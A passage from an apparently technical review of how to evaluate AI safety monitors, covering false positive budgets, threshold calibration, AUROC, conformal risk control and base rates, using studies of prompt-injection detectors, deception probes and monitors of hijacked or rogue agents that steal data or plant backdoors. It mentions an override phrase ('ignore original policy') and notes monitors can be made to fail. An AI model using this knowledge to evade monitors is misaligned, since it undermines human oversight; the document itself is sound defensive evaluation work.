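NotInject contains no attacks, so a result on it should be reported with the monitor's catch rate at the same threshold. Li and Liu found that two systems, LakeraGuard and LlamaGuard3, did well on NotInject but were weak at catching attacks.

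The three levels allow a more specific test, because if trigger words cause the flags, sentences with more of them should be flagged more often. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, found this pattern in three families of guard model, Qwen3Guard, WildGuard and Granite Guardian. Their own model, LLaDA-Guard, flagged none of the sentences at any level. It compares how well the labels "safe" and "unsafe" each explain the whole text, which should make it less sensitive to single words. It also had the best average F1 on six test sets that mix harmful and harmless cases, so it didn't pass this test by never flagging anything. The rising flag rates are good evidence that the other models rely on trigger words, but not proof, because a sentence with three such words may also be odder or closer in topic to a real attack.

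XSTest and OR-Bench apply the same idea to chatbots. They contain harmless requests that sound harmful and measure how often a chatbot refuses them, which is called over-refusal. Researchers can test a monitor on the same requests by counting flags instead of refusals. A good result on one set may not carry over to another. In the comparison by Lek and colleagues, WildGuard had the highest F1 of 13 models on XSTest, at 0.95, but it flagged 23% of the harmless prompts in PHTest, a similar set that includes questions such as how to kill a mosquito. The smaller Granite Guardian model scored 0.80 on XSTest and flagged 72% of the harmless PHTest prompts.

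### False positives by source of record

Benign cases can also differ in how they were produced, and a pooled rate hides this. In *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) audited their own system, CASCADE, record by record. The Model Context Protocol is a standard way of connecting language models to tools. CASCADE passes each text through a module of fixed rules and then through later stages that can overturn the module's verdict. It then allows the text, blocks it or refers it to a person. The figures here count both blocks and referrals as flags.

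Of the 1,521 benign records in the test, 774 were original texts and 747 were copies of those texts inside a wrapper, a fixed opening that makes the text look like part of an exchange with a tool.

| Benign records | Flagged by the whole system | Flagged by its rule module |
|---|---|---|
| 774 originals | 19.9% | 7.0% |
| 747 wrapped copies | 3.2% | 100% |
| All 1,521 pooled | 11.7% | 52.7% |

The pooled 11.7% doesn't describe the system's behaviour on either group, and it depends on how many wrapped copies the researchers made. If they had made twice as many, flagged at the same rate, it would have fallen to 8.9% with no change to the system. The rule module's 52.7% is just as uninformative, because the module flagged every wrapped text and few of the others. Like Leong's detector, it flags everything within one class, but here the later stages cleared nearly all of those flags.

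Because each wrapped record is a copy of an original, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş could compare the same text in both forms. Across the 747 benign pairs, the system flagged 21.2% of the texts on their own and 3.2% inside the wrapper, so the wrapper caused the difference. Wrapping malicious texts instead raised the catch rate from 86.0% to 98.0%. Their wrappers were different and contained phrases such as "ignore original policy". A rule based only on the wrapper would have caught 72.8% of all the attacks in the test with no false alarms. A prospective user should look at the results on distinct texts with no wrapper, where the system's catch rate was 85.8% and its false positive rate was 21.1%.

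The audit also found errors in the labels. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş read eight of the system's false positives, picked at random from those a simpler rule engine had not flagged. Four were ordinary requests, such as how to repair a cracked pipe. One was a request for software to hijack a vehicle's controls, which the test set had wrongly labelled benign. Eight records are too few to estimate an error rate, but reading them takes a few minutes, and any team that reports false positives could read a sample of its own.

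### Weighting each kind by its share of traffic

People who build monitors sometimes object that hard negatives exaggerate the error rate, since researchers choose them to cause mistakes. The objection is fair when a paper presents the hard-negative rate as the rate to expect in use, or pools hard negatives with other benign cases. Karunanidhi's benign sets had 339 NotInject sentences and 1,500 ordinary texts. Pooling them would give ProtectAI's detector a false positive rate of about 11%. That rate would be right only for an operator whose benign traffic was about 18% text resembling NotInject. Karunanidhi reported the NotInject results separately to avoid mixing the two sets.

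With a separate false positive rate for each kind of benign case, operators can calculate their own overall rate. They multiply each kind's rate by its share of their benign traffic, then add the products. The results below are for ProtectAI's detector, with the Dolly texts representing the rest of the benign traffic.

| Share of benign traffic resembling NotInject | 0% | 1% | 5% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
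| Overall false positive rate | 3.9% | 4.3% | 5.8% | 11.7% |

This weighted rate is also the right one for estimating precision. A team can find the shares by sorting a random sample of its benign traffic by hand. If 1% of the traffic resembles NotInject, a sample of 500 will contain about five such cases. Five cases are enough to estimate the share roughly but far too few to measure how often the monitor flags them, so a separate set of hard negatives is worth having. The weakness of this approach is that it assumes synthetic sentences are as hard as the real cases they stand for, though the few real cases in the sample offer a crude check.

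The hard-negative rate matters even when hard negatives are a small share of benign messages, because the errors fall on particular people. At a company where 1% of benign messages resemble NotInject, the overall false-positive rate of 4.3% might be acceptable. But the detector would flag about two in five of the messages in that 1%, and the security team would get most of those flags if it sends most of those messages, since its work involves writing about attacks.

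## Fixing the threshold at a false positive budget

A team that knows its benign traffic can decide how many false alarms it will accept, which is its false positive budget, and set the monitor's threshold to match. Comparing monitors at the same budget removes the easiest way to raise a catch rate, which is to flag more of everything. A monitor that flags every case has a false positive rate of 100%, so it can't meet any lower budget.

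### The procedure

1. Choose the budget before seeing any results, based on how many false alarms people can review, and state what it counts (tokens, turns or whole sessions).
2. Collect benign cases that resemble the traffic the monitor will see, and divide them into a calibration set and a test set. Keep near-copies of the same case together.
3. Score the calibration set and make the threshold as low as the budget allows. With 2,000 cases and a 1% budget, the monitor may flag 20, so the threshold goes just above the 21st highest score.
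4. Freeze the threshold, along with the monitor's prompt, its model version and anything else that affects its scores.
5. Run the monitor on the test set and on harmful cases. Report the catch rate and the false positive rate that the monitor had on the test set.

The threshold can be set without harmful cases, which helps because real attacks are usually scarce. The test set must contain different cases from those used to set the threshold, because the threshold always meets the false positive budget on those.

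Karne and Balaji (2026), in *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*, tested guard models that screen instructions to kitchen robots. They set each guard's threshold so that it flagged 1% of 10,000 benign chat prompts, then used the same threshold on the robot instructions. Three guards flagged 92% to 98% of the instructions that stated a harmful purpose and none of the 51 harmless controls. They flagged at most 6% of the instructions that only implied the harm, such as a request to turn on a stove that the cat likes to sit on.

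Chat prompts may not represent robot instructions well, so Karne and Balaji also set thresholds using 71 benign robot instructions, allowing one false alarm (1.4%). This raised the catch rate of one guard, WildGuard, on implied harm from 0% to 33%, and it still flagged no controls. The threshold from chat prompts had been stricter than robot instructions required.

A threshold can also turn out too loose. When Karne and Balaji allowed seven false alarms among the 71 instructions (9.9%), Qwen3Guard flagged 13 of the 51 controls, or 25%. A variant that also treats "controversial" content as unsafe flagged none of them. Both had the same nominal budget, so a catch rate quoted "at 10% false positives" would hide this large difference unless the achieved false positive rate were reported with it.

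### Why AUROC does not settle the matter

Suppose a monitor's benign and harmful scores are each normally distributed with standard deviation 1, with means of 0 and 2 respectively. A random harmful score minus a random benign one then has mean 2 and standard deviation √2. This difference is positive 92% of the time, so the AUROC is 0.92.

A monitor that flags only 1% of benign cases needs a threshold of 2.33. That is higher than the average harmful score, and only 37% of harmful cases reach it. With a budget of 0.1%, the threshold rises to 3.09 and the catch rate drops to 14%.

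Monitors with the same AUROC can have very different catch rates if their scores are distributed differently. The table adds two monitors with an AUROC of 0.92, one whose harmful scores have twice the spread and one whose harmful scores have half the spread. Their means differ to keep the AUROC the same.

| Harmful scores | AUROC | Catch rate at 0.1% FPR | 1% | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
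| Mean 2, standard deviation 1 | 0.92 | 14% | 37% | 64% | 76% | 88% |
| Mean 3.16, standard deviation 2 | 0.92 | 51% | 66% | 78% | 83% | 88% |
| Mean 1.58, standard deviation 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.1% | 7% | 45% | 73% | 93% |

At a 1% false positive budget, the catch rate ranges from 7% to 66%. A wide spread of scores helps here because it puts a good share of attacks far above any benign case. The monitor with the narrow spread makes up for this at false positive rates near 20%. Few teams could tolerate such rates, but AUROC gives that part of the curve as much weight as any other.

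The same thing happens with real monitors. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) trained several probes to recognise high-stakes situations. The table compares two of them, one that uses the difference between the average activations of the two classes and one that is a logistic regression on the last token.

| Probe | Test data | AUROC | Catch rate at 1% FPR |
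|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages | Like the training data | 0.962 | 39.8% |
| Logistic regression | Like the training data | 0.968 | 68.4% |
| Difference of averages | Real conversations | 0.737 | 2.3% |
| Logistic regression | Real conversations | 0.686 | 5.5% |

The logistic regression and difference-of-averages probes have almost the same AUROC on data like the training data, but logistic regression catches far more at the fixed false positive budget. On real conversations, where neither probe would be much use, the difference-of-averages probe has the higher AUROC but the lower catch rate.

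Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, fixed thresholds on separate data before testing. One monitor, with an AUROC of 0.957, caught 64.2% of high-stakes messages at a 5% false positive budget. Gao also tested probes on AgentDojo, a set of tasks in which attackers plant instructions in the data that an agent's tools return. One probe used the agent's activations, taken just after the agent received such an instruction, to predict whether the agent would obey it. The probe had an AUROC of 0.922, but at a 5% budget it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed at least once in ten attempts.

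Part of that gap arises because the AUROC compared single attempts, whereas the budget counted a case as a false alarm if any of its safe attempts set off the alarm. Gao also labels the result as having too little support, because it fell short of the minimum of 40 harmful cases set in advance. Even so, an operator who had seen only the AUROC of 0.922 would have expected a result much better than zero.

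### Partial AUROC

Partial AUROC is the area under the left end of the ROC curve, for example from a false positive rate of 0 to 1%. Dividing that area by the width of that range gives the average catch rate over all budgets up to 1%, which is 0.5% for random flagging. For the three monitors with normal scores, the averages are about 26%, 60% and 3%, in the order of the table, so partial AUROC separates monitors that full AUROC ranks as equal.

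*LeakBoost* (2026), a paper on privacy attacks, reports partial AUROC beside the catch rate at low false positive rates, and argues that partial AUROC is more stable because it summarises a range of thresholds. But that range includes budgets stricter than the one a team will use. Partial AUROC also needs a stated scale. The software library scikit-learn, for instance, rescales it so that random flagging gets 0.5, which turns the 26% average catch rate into 0.63. A reader who mistook 0.63 for the average catch rate would think the monitor catches more than twice as much as it does.

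### Where the practice comes from

In statistics, the Neyman-Pearson lemma, from 1933, identifies the test that catches the most true positives at any fixed false positive rate. That test sets a threshold on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the observed data would be under one hypothesis than under the other. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) points out that many areas of computer security also design detectors around low false positive rates.

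Carlini and colleagues argued for the same practice in membership inference, an attack that tries to tell whether a particular record was in a model's training data. Researchers had mostly rated these attacks by AUROC or by accuracy on a balanced test set. Carlini and colleagues compared two hypothetical attacks. One identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random for everyone else, and the other is right 50.05% of the time for everybody. Both have an overall accuracy of 50.05%, but only the first could expose anyone, even though its AUROC is barely above 0.5, the score for random guessing.

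They found the reverse problem in a real attack that classifies a record as training data if the model fits it well. Its balanced accuracy was 60%, but only 48% of the 1% of records it ranked most likely to be training data actually were. At a 0.1% false positive rate it identified no training records, and it did no better than chance at any false positive rate below 20%. The attack was good at recognising records that had *not* been in the training data, which balanced accuracy counts equally.

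The argument applies to AI monitors because a reviewer acts on flags, just as an attacker acts on claims of membership. Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the catch rate at a fixed low false positive rate, such as 0.1% or 0.001%. They also recommend plotting the whole ROC curve on logarithmic axes, because an ordinary plot squeezes the low false positive rates against its left edge.

*Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) described a growing consensus in membership inference research for reporting the catch rate at low false positive rates over average accuracy. Researchers working on agent monitors have been slower to adopt this practice. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) audited eleven evaluations of detectors for compromised or anomalous agents. Their summary lists a catch rate at a fixed false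 positive rate for only one, that of LlamaFirewall, a set of open-source defences from Meta.

### How many benign cases a budget needs

With fewer than 100 benign cases, a single false alarm exceeds a 1% budget. The threshold then has to sit above the highest-scoring benign case, so that one case determines it. Karne and Balaji had only 40 to 47 benign instructions to set each probe's threshold. In one round, one probe's highest benign score was 0.0009 on a scale from 0 to 1. With the threshold there, the probe flagged 6 of the 10 harmless controls for the held-out task. Karne and Balaji call their probe rates "indicative only".

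The 71 benign robot instructions were also a small sample. At the threshold that allowed one false alarm, the robot completed the task without a flag from Qwen3Guard in 85% of its runs on requests that plainly stated a harmful effect. The 95% confidence interval, which accounts for the chance of drawing different benign instructions, runs from 5% to 98%. Few papers calculate this interval, though most published results would have a narrower one.

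Bajwa and Poesio report "n/a" for the catch rate at 1% false positives when a test set has fewer than 100 benign cases. Their best deception probe had an AUROC of 0.992 on one such set, which has 27 honest examples. The catch rate with no false alarms among those 27 is easy to calculate, but calling it a catch rate at 1% would be misleading.

Checking the false positive rate a monitor actually achieves takes even more cases. If the true rate is p, the chance that the monitor flags none of n independent benign cases is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives a 95% upper confidence bound of about 3/n. A monitor that raises no false alarms in 100 cases could therefore still have a true rate of 3%, three times a 1% budget. It takes about 300 cases without a false alarm to show that the rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%.

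Some papers now report an upper limit on the false positive rate alongside the measured rate. Abbasi and colleagues tested a text classifier that flagged none of 825 negative sessions, and they report its false positive rate as 0.000 with an upper limit of 0.004. Karne and Balaji note that a guard that flags none of 51 instructions could still have a true rate of up to 7%. The shortcut 3/n gives 6%, and their figure is higher because a two-sided 95% interval leaves only 2.5% above its upper end.

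The formula applies to independent cases. Ten runs of one task, or ten rewordings of one prompt, add much less information than ten separate tasks, which is another reason to keep near-copies together when dividing the data.

### Tied scores

A monitor can miss its false positive budget because too many cases have the same score. In *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, King, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected agent sessions with a record of the requests the agent's programs made to the operating system. One of their monitors, the general language model Qwen3-80B, judged each session and gave a confidence score. At its ordinary cut-off, it caught 73.2% of 731 malicious sessions and flagged 7.3% of 1,140 sessions with no confirmed attack.

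| False positive ceiling | Flags scores above | Achieved FPR | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.95 | 0% | 0.7% |
| 5% | 0.95 | 0% | 0.7% |
| 10% | 0.05 | 7.3% | 73.3% |

For the 5% ceiling, King and colleagues set the threshold at the 57th highest score among the 1,140 negative sessions, since 57 is 5% of 1,140, and flagged only sessions that scored strictly higher. The 57th highest score and the highest score were both 0.95, so at least 57 negative sessions were tied at the top. The threshold therefore flagged no negative sessions, but it also missed nearly every attack that the model had caught.

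The detection rate falls from 73.2% to 0.7% because the model's scores are too coarse for the budget, not because the model can't tell attacks from ordinary work. A team could flag a random 69% of the sessions that scored above 0.05, which would lower the false positive rate to 5% and still catch about half of the attacks. A finer score would be better, because it wouldn't leave alerts to chance. With an open model, for example, Abbasi and colleagues used the probability that the model assigned to the word "true" in its verdict. For a model that didn't provide this probability, they had to count the steps it flagged in each session, which produces many ties.

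Papers should also state whether the monitor flags cases that score exactly at the threshold. This hardly matters with continuous scores, but when many cases share a score of 0.95, flagging "at or above 0.95" catches many more cases than flagging "above 0.95".

Scores can also cluster without being exactly equal. Karne and Balaji found that most scores from gpt-oss-safeguard, an open guard model from OpenAI, were so close to 1 that the threshold for a 1% budget fell within a hundred-millionth of 1. Some verdicts depended on random variation between runs, so Karne and Balaji ran the model three times and counted a flag only if two runs agreed.

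A ready-made tool may not come with a usable score. King and colleagues applied the default rules of Falco, a widely used security tool for Linux servers that raises an alert when any rule matches. Every session matched at least one rule, so Falco caught 100% of attacks with a false positive rate of 100%. The rules flag actions such as opening a shell, which is suspicious on a server but routine for a coding agent. Counting how many rules a session matched gives a score with a movable threshold, but its AUROC was only about 0.57, so the default rules would not have made a useful monitor at any false positive budget.

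### Conformal risk control

Even a fine-grained score with a carefully chosen threshold can exceed its budget on new data by bad luck. Conformal risk control is a way of choosing the threshold that allows for this. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, use it for monitors that check a model's output while the model is still writing. For n benign calibration cases and a budget α, it picks the lowest threshold at which the number of flagged calibration cases, k, satisfies

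(k + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ α.

The extra 1 stands for the next benign case to arrive. If that case comes from the same source as the others, it is equally likely to hold any of the n + 1 places when all the cases are ranked by score. Even at the lowest threshold that flags only k calibration cases, the monitor flags the new case only if it ranks in the top k + 1. The chance of that is (k + 1) ÷ (n + 1), which the rule keeps within the budget. With 1,000 calibration cases and a 1% budget, k can be at most 9, whereas simply flagging 1% of those cases would allow 10.

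This guarantee holds on average across the calibration sets a team might have drawn. The team has only one, and it may produce a threshold that is too low. With 99 benign cases and a 1% budget, the method puts the threshold just above the highest benign score. The true false positive rate will exceed 1% for about 37% of calibration sets, and 3% for about 5% of them.

Schirmer and colleagues also describe a stricter version, which keeps the true rate within budget for all but a small share of calibration sets, such as 5%. Gao uses an exact form of this based on ranks. With 1,000 cases and a 1% budget, it allows 4 flagged calibration cases instead of 9, so the threshold is higher and the catch rate lower. The stricter version also needs more data before it can set any threshold:

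| Budget | Fewest benign cases, guarantee on average | Fewest benign cases, guarantee with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |

With fewer cases than this, the monitor never flags. *ConfGuard* (2026) describes a monitor for AI agents that plan machine maintenance. Each half of its data had only 50 calibration engines, too few for a 1% budget, so the method set the threshold to infinity. In one of Gao's tests, on agents that use business software, only 23 benign calibration cases were independent, too few even for a 10% budget at 95% confidence. The probe's AUROC was 0.874, but Gao reports that no threshold was available and does not present the resulting false positive rate of zero as a success.

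The guarantee covers only the false alarm rate, not the catch rate. A monitor that flags 1% of cases at random meets a 1% budget. Schirmer and colleagues kept false alarms under control on two collections of harmful conversations. On one, where the classifier had been trained on similar data, the monitor caught nearly everything. On the other, it used Llama Guard, a general-purpose guard model, and its catch rate stayed below 80% even at loose budgets.

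The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the calibration cases together with future ones would not change how probable the data are. For a limit on false alarms, only the benign cases have to meet this assumption, so attackers who change their methods can sharply lower the catch rate without affecting the guarantee, as long as they can't alter benign traffic. But benign traffic also changes without attackers, whenever users find new tasks, the company connects a new tool or a developer updates the model.

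*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) applies the method to the tool calls of language models and finds that frozen thresholds exceed their budget more often as the data move away from the calibration set. A single threshold from conformal risk control stayed within budget in 12 of 24 test conditions, a simple fixed threshold in 14, and fixed thresholds for separate groups of cases in 19. The paper suggests measuring how far the mix of cases has shifted and recalibrating when the shift nears the point where the old threshold fails. That seems sensible, since a guarantee based on last quarter's traffic may not hold if this quarter's traffic is different.

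### Threshold drift

A threshold's false positive rate can change a lot even between two parts of the same benchmark. On AgentDojo, Gao's thresholds for a 10% budget produced false positive rates of 18.7% and 20.0% on the test cases.

Abbasi and colleagues measured how well detectors work when an agent's tools become unfamiliar. They trained detectors on synthetic agent sessions from five fields, such as banking and email, and set each threshold to catch 80% of the attacks in the training data. One detector was a logistic regression that used the number of calls to each tool and ten general features, such as session length. Another was a small recurrent network that processed the tool calls in order. At test time, the researchers hid the tool names and left the sessions otherwise unchanged.

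| Detector | FPR, names visible | FPR, names hidden | AUROC, names visible | AUROC, names hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 19.2% | 65.7% | 0.879 | 0.787 |
| Recurrent network | 4.5% | 73.7% | 0.936 | 0.674 |

With the names hidden, the logistic regression still ranked sessions fairly well, and its AUROC fell moderately. At the frozen threshold, however, it flagged two thirds of the sessions that contained no attack.

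The cause is that training never covered sessions where all the tool counts are zero, which happens when a detector recognises none of the tools. The logistic regression turned those zeros into a constant that pushed every session's score toward "attack". This raises both the catch rate and the false positive rate, so a team tracking only catches would have thought the detector was improving as it drifted toward flagging everything.

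Training can prevent this failure. When Abbasi and colleagues replaced a random fifth of the tool names with "unknown" while training the recurrent network, its false positive rate stayed between 5.3% and 7.0% however many names they hid. The false positive rate at a fixed threshold can shift for other reasons, though. A third detector worked from the text of each step and had no untrained inputs. Its false positive rate was 0.1% on fields it had trained on. When they held out a whole field from training, the same threshold was too low for three of the five fields, where the false positive rate rose to between 4.6% and 10.6%, and too high for banking and email, where the catch rate fell to 34.5% and 62.0%.

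A team without labelled local data can still adjust the threshold until the monitor's flag rate returns to its old level. Abbasi and colleagues tried this with 200 unlabelled sessions from each new field. The logistic regression's false positive rate fell from 50–72% to 22–31%. For the recurrent network, in a version of the test where 2% of sessions were attacks, the catch rate fell to 12–27%. Matching the old flag rate restores the old workload but doesn't fix a ranking that has got worse. A labelled sample of recent benign traffic is a better check. If nobody can label 300 sessions, 50 would be enough to reveal a false positive rate of 66%.

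### Flags by default

A language model used as a monitor sometimes refuses to answer or gives an answer that the surrounding software can't read, so the software needs a default. AlignmentCheck, the part of LlamaFirewall that judges an agent's actions, flags the step by default.

Abbasi and colleagues ran AlignmentCheck's prompt on Claude Sonnet 5.5 with recorded sessions from AgentDojo, and the model refused 174 times. The false positive rate on 392 benign sessions was 3.8% (15 sessions) with refusals counted as flags and 2.8% (11 sessions) without them. About a quarter of the false alarms therefore came from counting refusals as flags and not from any judgement about the session. When they ran the same prompt on an open Llama model and restricted its output to the required format, every answer was readable.

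Flagging a case by default when the monitor refuses or gives an unreadable answer makes sense in deployment, because otherwise an attacker could get past the monitor by making it fail. In an evaluation, this rule can make a broken monitor look vigilant, since a monitor that gave only unreadable answers would have a 100% catch rate. An evaluation should therefore count refusals and unreadable answers separately for harmful and benign cases, and report the catch rate and false positive rate with and without them.

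Default flags also limit which budgets a monitor can meet, because they don't depend on the score and raising the threshold doesn't remove them. If a monitor gives unreadable answers on 2% of benign cases and those cases are flagged by default, its false positive rate can't fall below 2%, however well it ranks the rest.

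## Allowing for how rare attacks are

A false positive budget limits the share of benign cases that a monitor flags. The share of its flags that are correct also depends on how common harmful cases are. In the running example, 1% of exchanges are harmful and 45% of the selective monitor's flags are correct. If only 0.1% were harmful, only 7% of the same monitor's flags would be correct at the same threshold.

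The base-rate fallacy is judging how likely a flag is to be right by the monitor's error rates alone, ignoring how rare attacks are. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of whether monitors can foresee an agent's misconduct, gives the example of a detector that catches 90% of malicious queries and clears 90% of benign ones, when 8 queries in 100 are malicious. It flags about 7 of those 8 and about 9 of the 92 benign ones, so only 44% of its flags are right, though many people would guess 90%.

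### Bayes' rule for precision

Suppose a share b of N cases is harmful, and a monitor has catch rate T and false positive rate F. It flags T × b × N harmful cases and F × (1 − b) × N benign ones. Dividing the harmful flags by all the flags gives Bayes' rule for precision:

precision = T × b ÷ (T × b + F × (1 − b))

The rule is easier to use with odds. Dividing the harmful flags by the benign flags gives

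odds that a flagged case is harmful = (b ÷ (1 − b)) × (T ÷ F).

The first factor is the odds that a case is harmful before anyone has looked at it. The second is the catch rate divided by the false positive rate, which statisticians call the likelihood ratio, and it is the only factor that depends on the monitor. A monitor that flags everything, or flags at random, has a ratio of 1, so its flags don't change the odds. The selective monitor, which catches 80% of harmful cases and flags 1% of benign ones, has a ratio of 80.

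| Catch rate ÷ FPR | Precision at b = 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (flags everything) | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 4 | 0.04% | 0.4% | 3.9% | 31% |
| 17 | 0.17% | 1.7% | 15% | 65% |
| 80 (selective monitor) | 0.8% | 7.4% | 45% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 9.1% | 50% | 91% | 99% |

For half the flags to be right, the ratio of the catch rate to the false positive rate has to equal the odds against harm, which are 99 to 1 at a base rate of 1% and 999 to 1 at 0.1%. Because the catch rate can't go above 100%, the false positive rate has to be about as low as the base rate, or lower.

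Abbasi and colleagues credit this argument in computer security to Stefan Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). Intrusion detectors search network logs for signs of an attack, and nearly all log records are harmless. Suppose 10 records in 100,000 come from an attack, and a detector flags all 10 along with 1% of the rest. It raises about 1,000 false alarms, so about 1% of its alerts are right. Because it already catches every attack record, it can improve its precision only by raising fewer false alarms. For half its alerts to be right, it would need a false positive rate of 0.01%.

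### StepShield at an 8.1% base rate

Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026), in *StepShield*, applied the rule to monitors of coding agents. Their data are synthetic records of agents, some of which go rogue by, for example, stealing data or installing a backdoor. They measured each monitor's rates on 108 rogue and 108 clean sessions, then projected the precision of two monitors to a base rate of 8.1%, the share of rogue sessions in their larger test set. The table extends the calculation to all four monitors and to 10,000 sessions.

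| Monitor | Catch rate | FPR | Ratio | Flags | Rogue sessions flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 847 text patterns | 86.1% | 77.8% | 1.1 | 7,847 | 697 | 0.089 |
| 23 kinds of behavioural rule | 24.1% | 25.0% | 0.96 | 2,493 | 195 | 0.078 |
| Patterns, then a model for unclear steps | 75.9% | 44.4% | 1.7 | 4,695 | 615 | 0.13 |
| Language model as judge | 95.4% | 5.6% | 17 | 1,287 | 773 | 0.60 |
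| Flags everything | 100% | 100% | 1 | 10,000 | 810 | 0.081 |

The pattern matcher catches 86% of attacks, but only 8.9% of its flags are correct, compared with 8.1% for flagging everything. A reviewer would find attacks almost as often by picking sessions at random.

Even the pattern matcher's correct flags look accidental. Felicia and colleagues counted a rogue session as caught if the monitor flagged any step in it, and they recorded which step it flagged first. On average, the pattern matcher's first flag came five steps before the agent did anything wrong. Only 23% of its catches came at the first rogue step or within three steps after it, compared with the 24% expected from a monitor that flags every session at a random step.

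The judge's precision of 0.60 is uncertain because its false positive rate is based on only 6 false alarms in 108 clean sessions. The 95% interval for that rate runs from about 2.6% to 11.6%, so precision at an 8.1% base rate could be from about 0.42 to 0.76, even if the catch rate is exact.

The choice of clean sessions matters more. On a second set of 639 rogue and 639 clean sessions, the judge caught only 62% of the rogue ones and flagged 36.4% of the clean ones, which implies a precision of 0.13. The pattern matcher flagged 18.6% of those clean sessions, reversing which monitor had the lower false positive rate. Felicia and colleagues prefer the smaller set because they wrote the patterns using the same templates they used to produce the larger one. That could explain why the pattern matcher did better there, but it is hard to see why it would make a general language model do so much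 worse. Until someone explains the gap, 0.60 is best read as the result on one set of clean sessions.

### Why precision does not carry over

A precision figure applies only at the base rate of the test that produced it. Felicia and colleagues report a precision of 0.99 for another judge, OpenAI's o4-mini, on their set of 108 rogue and 108 clean sessions. With the same detection and false-alarm rates, its precision would be 0.89 at their own base rate of 8.1%, and 0.49 at 1%.

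*Prevalence Determines Precision* (Huang, Wan and Ou, 2026) measured this effect outside AI, in a setting where every flag could be checked. Their detector looks for sudden moves in share-index futures and infers that an official economic announcement took place. They ran it on three lists of candidate times and compared the results with the official release calendar.

| Candidate times | Share with a real announcement | Measured precision |
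|---|---|---|
| US central bank meetings | 100% | 1.00 |
| First Fridays of the month (jobs report) | 82% | 0.91 |
| Business days 6 to 16 (inflation report) | 10.5% | 0.18 |

Averaging the detector's precision on the first two lists would predict 0.955 for the third, but the measured precision was 0.183. Bayes' rule, given the third list's base rate and catch rate, predicts 0.177. The perfect score on the first list is no evidence that the detector works, because every candidate there was real and a detector that accepted everything would also have scored 1.00.

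Tests of AI monitors usually resemble the first two lists more than the third. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations. In the test sets that mixed attacks or anomalies with normal cases, the attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of cases, and none of the eleven evaluations varied that share.

If attacks are rare in practice, a test set that is half attacks can rank monitors in the wrong order. In *Unknown Unknowns*, Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026) asked language models to spot covert manipulation in chatbot replies, half of which contained it. When the models were given no description of what to look for, Gemma3-12B flagged 99% of the manipulative replies and 90% of the clean ones, while OpenAI's o3 flagged 48% of the manipulative replies and 3% of the clean ones. Gemma had the higher F1 score, 0.69 against 0.57, though flagging every reply would have scored 0.67.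 If only 1% of replies were manipulative, about 14% of o3's flags would be correct, compared with 1.1% of Gemma's.

In *PreAct-Bench*, which is also balanced, the small model Qwen3-0.6B scored an F1 of 0.667 in all five subject areas. That is the score a monitor would get by flagging everything, and it put the model above GPT-4o.

### Hijacked agents at a 2% attack rate

Abbasi and colleagues tested the detectors described earlier on 831 hijacked sessions and 825 others. The trained detectors used thresholds set to catch 80% of the attacks in the training data. AlignmentCheck, which needs no training, used its own rule in the results below: it flags a session if it flags any step. To account for how rare attacks are, they then used Bayes' rule to calculate precision at attack rates from 1% to 10%. Discarding attacks until only 2% of the test sessions were hijacked would have left about 17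 attacks for measuring the catch rate. An earlier version of the study did discard attacks, and one of its confidence intervals was about two and a half times as wide.

| Detector | AUROC | Catch rate | FPR | Precision at 2% | Alerts per 1,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.879 | 77.1% | 19.2% | 0.076 | 203 |
| Recurrent network | 0.936 | 68.2% | 4.5% | 0.238 | 58 |
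| AlignmentCheck, Llama 3.3 | 0.856 | 84.7% | 22.1% | 0.073 | 233 |
| AlignmentCheck, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.817 | 87.4% | 31.3% | 0.054 | 324 |
| Text classifier | 0.999 | 76.3% | 0% | at least 0.77 | 15 |

At a 2% attack rate, the logistic regression raises 12.2 false alerts for every true one, and at 0.1% its precision falls to 0.004. Yet its AUROC is 0.879, which most papers would consider good.

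Only the text classifier has a precision above one half. The program that generated the synthetic sessions used different templates for attacked and benign ones, and the classifier achieved this precision by learning to recognise the templates. It flagged none of the AgentDojo sessions at the same threshold.

The mix of benign sessions affected precision about as much as the attack rate did. The logistic regression flagged 11.8% of ordinary benign sessions and 38.7% of the hard negatives. The table gives the model's precision at a 2% attack rate for three mixes.

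| Benign sessions in the test | FPR | Precision at 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary only | 11.8% | 0.117 |
| 73% ordinary, 27% hard negatives | 19.2% | 0.076 |
| Hard negatives only | 38.7% | 0.039 |

Precision triples from the bottom row to the top. Raising the attack rate from 2% to about 6% would have the same effect, because the odds form multiplies the two factors. A precision figure therefore needs to come with both the base rate and the benign mix, but papers that give the base rate often omit the benign mix.

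A monitor's precision can depend heavily on the benign cases used to test it. At a 2% attack rate, AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 had a precision of 0.054 on the synthetic sessions and 0.32 on AgentDojo. It caught nearly the same share of attacks on both, but it flagged 31.3% of the benign synthetic sessions and 3.8% of the benign AgentDojo sessions.

### What stays fixed when the base rate changes

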